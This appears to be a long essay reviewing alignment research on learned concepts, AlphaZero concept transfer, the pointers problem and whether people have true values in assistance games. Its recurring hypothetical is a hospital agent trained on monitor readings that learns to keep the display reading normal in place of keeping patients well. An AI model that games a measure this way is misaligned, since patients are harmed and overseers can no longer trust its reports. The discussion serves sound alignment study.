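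Their experiment with the board game Othello is closer to the example of the nurse and the monitor. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had learned enough about the board to predict moves, and little in their training required them to learn the rest. Similarly, an agent that only had to predict monitor readings might treat two patients alike if their readings were the same.

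Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). One given 100 positions represented the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

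Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them with a force, so both networks had found categories that astronomers would recognise. The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, because noise affected it less. A designer who selected only for accuracy would therefore choose ellipses over forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that this choice would fail in unfamiliar situations. If a rocket pushed a planet off its path, for instance, an agent would need the force to predict where the planet would go next.

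These results are weaker evidence against natural abstractions than they first appear. An ellipse and the planet's position on it at a given time fit Wentworth and Lorell's conditions fairly well. Both can be worked out from any good stretch of the orbit, and together they explain everything two stretches have in common. A learner that settles on ellipses is arguably doing what the hypothesis predicts. If so, the natural concept for predicting ordinary events may be the wrong one for judging a new action, such as making a display always read "normal".

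Liu and colleagues point out that their tests work only if researchers know what to look for. They could check for forces and ellipses because physicists already had both concepts. If a network had used a concept nobody had thought of, these tests would have missed it.

### Chess concepts that people had to learn

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still accurately read many human chess concepts from its trained network. This is better evidence for convergence than the comparisons of language and vision models, because AlphaZero couldn't have copied the concepts from people. However, it started with the same board, pieces and rules as human players, and these already supply many of the categories.

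In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared the line of play it chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

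In one chess position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and brings its pieces round to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores appear in a preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*:

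| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 afterwards. All four players improved, but the study had no control group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their notes but then chose another.

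If the improvement is real, some of the world's best players learned something from just four examples of each concept, even though they missed most of AlphaZero's ideas at first. That would suggest the gap between human and AI categories is small enough for teaching to help. The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. An agent might therefore sometimes teach people its categories instead of translating everything into theirs. But Schut and colleagues had discarded any concept that another AI system could not learn, so their study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard for people.

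### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Even a system that has the right concept may not act on it. In the discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who expected an advanced AI to understand what people mean, distinguished the problem of finding a concept in the AI from the problem of making the AI care about it. Suppose someone talks to an alien about human happiness until they fully agree on what it is. The alien may still not care whether any human is happy. Ngo thought this was a very different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts, whose concept refers to nothing.

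Ngo also imagined four aliens that would need very different kinds of instruction. One obeys any command it understands, and another learns from rewards. A third would take on human values only after brain surgery, and the last only after thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth replied that all four pose much the same problem, because people would have to specify what they want in every respect that matters. Commands would have to cover anything the alien wouldn't guess, rewards would have to go to the right behaviour, and the surgeon would have to find the right neurons.

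Suppose an agent on the ward has separate variables for a patient's health and the monitor's reading, and its designers reward it whenever the reading is normal. During training, aiming for healthy patients would earn almost as much reward as aiming for normal readings. But because the designers rewarded readings rather than health, the agent could understand exactly what the nurse means by "well" and still finish training with the goal of keeping readings normal.

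Other readers disagreed about how much AI systems understand. One doubted that an AI's concept of a fusion power generator would include the safety features that people take for granted, since people and an AI could use the same words for different things, as physicists of different eras have done with "gravity". A later commenter thought language models had more or less solved the problem. If someone asks a robot running GPT-4 to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table and doesn't look for other butter. This is progress, but the case is easy because the person can immediately see whether they have the butter.

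Training a model to behave well might also fail to make it use the ethical concepts it learned in earlier training. Suppose developers train a model on a set of ethical dilemmas, and it then does well on similar ones. It may be applying those concepts, or it may have learned a narrow habit that suits dilemmas of that kind. Its score could be the same either way, so developers would need to test it in quite different situations to tell which.

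### From language models to assistance games

None of the models in these experiments was playing a CIRL game. A language model learns mainly by predicting human text, and developers then train it further to be useful and to behave well. Its training doesn't give it an explicit probability distribution over a person's reward parameter, or make that person's reward its objective. Its behaviour therefore doesn't directly test either the case for assistance games or Steiner's objection to them.

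But language models could give an assistance agent a good set of categories to start with. Human text divides the world as people do, and a model can't predict it well without keeping track of when people would write "killed" or "happy". An agent built on such a model is much less likely to lack these categories than one that learns only from cameras and monitors. Designers could also use a language model to suggest what a person might value, as Merker and colleagues did in their simulations. A CIRL agent with a prior based on these suggestions would start with some probability that nurses care about their patients, and probably a high one.

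This would still leave open whether the model is a direct translator or a human simulator. A model that has learned when people call a patient "well" may have learned to recognise health, or only what people say when they see a normal reading. Text alone will often fit both possibilities, because people usually write what they believe.

The influence of human text might also weaken as developers train systems more on results. AlphaZero learned entirely from results, and it learned many human concepts and some new to grandmasters. In the few model families where Studdiford and colleagues could compare successive stages of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had little effect on how closely a model matched people. But those models had already learned from human text, and much longer reinforcement learning could have a larger effect.

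## Is there one correct account of what a person wants?

A CIRL game begins by drawing the reward parameter θ at random and showing it to the person, so the agent always has a right answer to find. Real people are not shown such a parameter, and several alignment researchers doubt that people already know what they want in this sense, or that there is a single right answer.

### Many models of one person

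Steiner has argued since 2019 that there is no one correct account of what a person wants. *Humans aren't agents* (Steiner, 2019) starts with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one dial and one switch for the furnace. It seems to want the house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing, as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. A description that covers more situations would mention only the voltage from the sensor and the signal to the furnace, and then we might as well stop talking about what the thermostat wants.

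An agent trying to help the thermostat would do different things under each description. If the thermostat wants a warm house, the agent should unblock the vents. If the thermostat wants a warm downstairs, the agent can leave the vents alone. If the thermostat wants a certain voltage, the agent can hold a lamp next to the sensor. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these the thermostat really wants, because wants are part of our models of the thermostat, not the thermostat itself.

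Steiner thinks the same is true of people. In the environment where humans evolved, a model could predict Steiner's behavior by assuming a desire for fresh fruit and vegetables. Once Doritos are available, the model has to assume a desire for things that taste good instead. Someone injected with heroin will act as if they want more of it, and predicting that takes anatomy and chemistry. As a model covers more situations, it looks less like an account of anyone's desires, and Steiner sees no level of detail at which the true values appear.

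CIRL also keeps a person's values in θ, separate from the agent's planning. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner doubts that values and planning can be separated. People care about how things last and change, so a utility function in the agent's native ontology would have to score entire histories of the world, which would make it far too big to build or use. The agent would instead have to keep consulting its model of people while it planned.

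In the discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, Steiner compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. For a wheel one metre across, using 3 makes the circumference about 14 centimetres too short. With 22/7 the error is about 1.3 millimetres, and with 355/113 it is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. No fraction equals pi exactly, so the best choice depends on how much precision someone needs and how much they want to remember. Choosing a model of a person involves a huge number of these trade-offs.

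The comparison understates the problem. Any two fractions close to pi are also close to each other, but two models can both predict the nurse's behavior well and still differ on whether the nurse cares about patients or readings.

Steiner concluded that we can't ask an AI to maximise people's true values, only to model people in a good way and satisfy the values in that model. Steiner found this somewhat reassuring, because there may be many acceptable models, whereas a single set of true values would be very hard to match exactly.

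### Objections to having no true values

One reader objected that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Another argued that if there is no fact about what someone wants overall, there is also no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem.

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a later series of posts, Steiner tries to describe what can go wrong without assuming that people have true values. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a measure tends to separate it from what people wanted it to measure. For example, if schools did everything they could to raise scores on one 100-question test, pupils would learn those 100 answers and little else. People usually apply this to AI by comparing the values the AI has learned with a person's true values. Steiner instead compares the sets of values we get from different reasonable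 models of the same person. These sets mostly agree in ordinary life but diverge in extreme situations.

According to *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, an AI behaves badly if it models people in a way they would disapprove of, settles disagreements between models in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences.

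Accepting more than one account can lead to different decisions from CIRL. Suppose both accounts of the nurse are acceptable, and the agent gives 90% probability to the one about readings. A CIRL agent averages the two by probability, values fixing the display at 92.1 and treatment at 90, and fixes the display. Steiner doesn't think acceptable accounts have to be averaged as if one of them were the true one. An agent could instead treat the large disagreement about the display as a warning and choose treatment, which is worth 90 on both accounts. But a reader pointed out that a warning about unfamiliar options doesn't help much when every option is unfamiliar, which can happen especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

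Steiner admits that the standard is circular, since an agent has to model people to find out which models they would disapprove of, but considers this acceptable. The circularity makes the agent's initial model important, because an agent that already believes the nurse cares only about readings may predict that the nurse would be happy with that description.

### A robot with a hard-coded goal

Wentworth agreed with Steiner that human values make no sense in a model made of atoms, and that a human body can be interpreted as wanting different things at different levels of description. But Wentworth denied that this makes the phrase "human values" ambiguous.

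Suppose Wentworth builds a robot and writes a utility function into its code. At the level of atoms, the robot's goals are no more real than a person's. Someone who studied its circuits might attribute a different goal to it than someone who studied its machine code. Yet it is clear what Wentworth means by "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot", because the phrase belongs to Wentworth's own model of the world, and that model determines the level of description. In the same way, "human values" belongs to the model people use to think about each other.

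Wentworth accepted that people probably don't rank every pair of options, but we can represent such a person as a group of sub-agents, each with a complete ranking. Each sub-agent still cares about latent variables in the person's model, so an agent learning the person's values has to find out what those variables correspond to.

The reply defends the idea that there is something to find, but it doesn't help an agent without the human model find it. Suppose an agent has the robot but not Wentworth's model of it. The code gives the robot a point for each bed it makes on the ward, and the agent has a record of the voltage in every wire. Wentworth can find the utility function by opening a file. The agent has no categories for files or beds, and many different goals stated in terms of voltages would fit its record. Knowing that the phrase is clear to Wentworth doesn't help the agent choose among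 them. Wentworth acknowledged that specifying what the phrase refers to in the real world is the pointers problem again.

It is also harder to say what a person wants than what the robot wants, because nobody wrote a utility function into the person. Under the human model, most nurses clearly want their patients to live, but it is less clear what a smoker who keeps saying they want to quit really wants. Two friends who know the smoker equally well could disagree about this without either obviously misusing the word "want".

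Despite their dispute, Steiner and Wentworth would have the agent start with much the same task. Steiner wrote in 2019 that an AI might have to learn from people how they model people. Wentworth's reply implies that the AI has to learn the model in which the term "human values" has its meaning.

Wentworth has since become more tentative about what "human values" means. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* urged people to say exactly what they mean, such as their own preferences, the preferences most people share, or the preferences people would have after reflection. Wentworth (2025), in *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, replied that the phrase is a placeholder for something in the human mind distinct from preferences, morals, goals or feelings. Wentworth can't yet fully say what that is, and found another researcher's criticisms of earlier attempts compelling, but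 still expects to work it out.

### Someone who says they want money

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, has also criticised CIRL for assuming that the person knows their true reward function. He thinks people have partial models, each containing clear preferences about the situations it covers. The concepts in these models have a firm meaning only in ordinary situations. Someone would have to combine the models to construct a complete reward function, and the person hasn't done this.

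In Armstrong's example, an AI asks someone what they really want, and they answer "money". It asks if they are sure, and they say yes. If the AI assumes people know their own reward function, it treats the answer as confirmed, so it sets about making money and ignores everything else.

Suppose the AI starts with a 10% probability that the person wants money for its own sake and a 90% probability that they want it for what it brings. It assumes that people know which is true and answer correctly 95% of the time. Each answer that they want money for its own sake multiplies the odds of that by 19. After two such answers the odds are 361 to 9, and the AI is about 98% sure, so it stops asking.

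On Armstrong's account, the two answers are much weaker evidence. In everyday life, having money and having what it brings usually go together, so people who want money for itself and people who want what it brings are about equally likely to say "money". A yes to the second question adds little evidence, because the person is consulting the same partial model. The probability should stay near 10%. The AI then has reason to ask about situations where money and the things people associate with it don't go together. Armstrong suggests asking what the person would think of having a lot of money if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them.

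A designer could fix part of this within CIRL by giving the agent a better model of how people answer questions. But Armstrong also objects that there may be no complete θ until someone combines the partial models. The result could depend on which situations the agent asks about first, so the agent would be helping to create the preferences it was supposed to learn. Armstrong admits that combining the partial models may fail, but the agent would at least investigate more before acting.

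### Learning about one's own values

Wentworth and David Lorell agree that people don't fully know their own values, but think people learn about their values rather than construct them. *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought gap* gives the example of someone who enjoys escamoles, then feels disgusted on finding out that they are ant larvae. The person later decides that the disgust comes from a built-in aversion to insects and has little to do with what they value, so they partly discount it. Wentworth and Lorell think the brain treats enjoyment and disgust as evidence about its values, much as someone treats wet pavement as evidence of rain until they learn that the sprinklers were on.

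It is still unclear what this evidence is about. Wentworth and Lorell suggest an answer in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can learn about him and predict what he will do, because the books consistently describe one boy. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly explains the reward signals in that person's brain. They acknowledge that this claim is empirical and could be false.

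The same test is supposed to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. A reader gave the example of rats that dislike very salty food until they are deprived of salt, and then like it. The rats' values may have changed, or they may have wanted the right balance of salt all along. Wentworth would choose whichever account explains the rewards more compactly.

Another reader doubted that reward signals could settle every case. Some people would happily enter a machine that gave them a perfect simulated life, while others are horrified because they care about the world outside. Both groups can explain their past rewards in a way that supports their view. Wentworth replied that latent variables often stay uncertain even given all the data. In a simple model of a gas, for example, the temperature sets how widely the particles' velocities vary, so someone who knows every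 velocity can still only estimate the temperature. With 10,000 velocities along one direction and a temperature near 300 kelvin, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 4 kelvin, even if no other particles existed.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a person in an assistance game is also trying to learn θ, and may never know it exactly. An agent that assumes the person already knows θ will misread the person's experiments. It might see someone order escamoles once, out of curiosity, and conclude that they like ant larvae. The agent also can't see the reward signals in the person's brain, so it has less evidence about the person's values than the person does.

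### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano doubts that even unlimited evidence about behaviour would be enough to show what a person wants. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a computer has unlimited processing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought researchers had made very little progress on the general case, even under these assumptions.

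The problem matters most when people want an agent to do better than they can. An agent that copied the 1840s doctor perfectly would skip the hand-washing too. To improve on the doctor, it has to decide which of the doctor's habits are mistakes, and it can't learn that by predicting the doctor's behavior more accurately. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair".

Assuming that people act roughly rationally, with some simple errors, has worked well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts that this assumption would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and it isn't clear what a person without flaws would do. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which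 is not what people want an AI to pursue for them.

Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question isn't well defined than to answer it. People would then have to decide what should replace it. A reader of Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025) hoped that better models of human cognition would show how to connect the idea of human values to something that does exist in the mind.

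### Solving the ontology problem or avoiding it

Christiano and Taylor disagreed about what this means for research on ontology. Taylor divided the problem of learning values into parts, one of which was translating between the person's ontology and the agent's. Christiano thought this was the wrong part to work on, because any solution to the easy goal inference problem would also deal with ontology. A good account of the doctor's mistakes, for instance, would have to include the belief in foul air. But he didn't see how a solution to the ontology problem would help an agent infer the doctor's goals.

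Taylor mostly agreed, but had two reasons for studying ontology anyway. An AI with a concrete physical task, such as making diamonds, needs to keep its concepts when it learns new physics, even if it never has to infer anyone's values. Taylor also saw few promising ways to work on goal inference directly. Taylor suggested that a few researchers might within a few years produce useful models for tasks like making diamonds, perhaps by letting an AI represent the world at several levels of abstraction at once. Christiano doubted that this would capture most of what people know. He pointed out that facts about his dog follow from physical data and the laws of physics, but nobody represents them that way.

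Christiano agreed that there was no promising way to do goal inference, but he said the problem was probably incoherent and designers should avoid any approach that depends on solving it. The alternatives he knew of rely on predicting what a person would do, or which actions they would approve of, which an agent could do without working out a θ. For example, people regularly turn down plans that would take away their autonomy, so an agent that predicts them well should learn to avoid such plans without having a definition of autonomy. Taylor came to favour looking for methods of this kind, which would use the AI's predictions but not its internal categories.

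The doctor is also a problem for these methods, because he would approve of opening the windows. Christiano acknowledged that imitating people, or planning in their ontology, works well only if people can develop a model of the world as good as the AI's. The AI could help by forecasting how many mothers would die under each plan, a number the doctor can understand without knowing about bacteria.

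This works only if the AI reports its forecasts honestly, so designers would still need a way to elicit what it knows. They would also have to decide which of the doctor's judgements it should predict. The doctor might say one thing at the end of a long night and another after studying the figures for a week. Choosing between them means deciding which one represents what the doctor wants, and Steiner thinks nobody can avoid choices of this kind.

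### What makes an ontology wrong

When Shah called Steiner's example an incorrect belief about the reward function, he assumed that there is a correct one. On that assumption, an agent that thinks the nurse cares about readings has a false belief if the nurse's θ is about patients, even if no observation will ever reveal the error. But if Christiano is right that the question is ill-posed, there may be no true θ that could make the belief false.

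Wentworth's account suggests testing instead whether the agent's variables match the human concepts they are supposed to represent. An agent that uses "the monitor reads normal" to mean "the patient is well" fails this test, even if everything it believes about monitors is true. More accurate predictions about monitors wouldn't fix the mismatch. The designers need a better translation between the agent's variables and human concepts, or at least a warning that the agent doesn't have one.

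Steiner considers an agent's ontology wrong if it leads the agent to model people in a way they would not endorse. Suppose an agent models someone addicted to heroin as wanting more heroin. This model predicts what the person will do and uses "wanting" in an ordinary sense. But the person may hate the craving and object to an assistant that counts it among their values. The agent could watch them buy heroin every day for a year and never discover this objection, so it would have to ask how they want to be understood.
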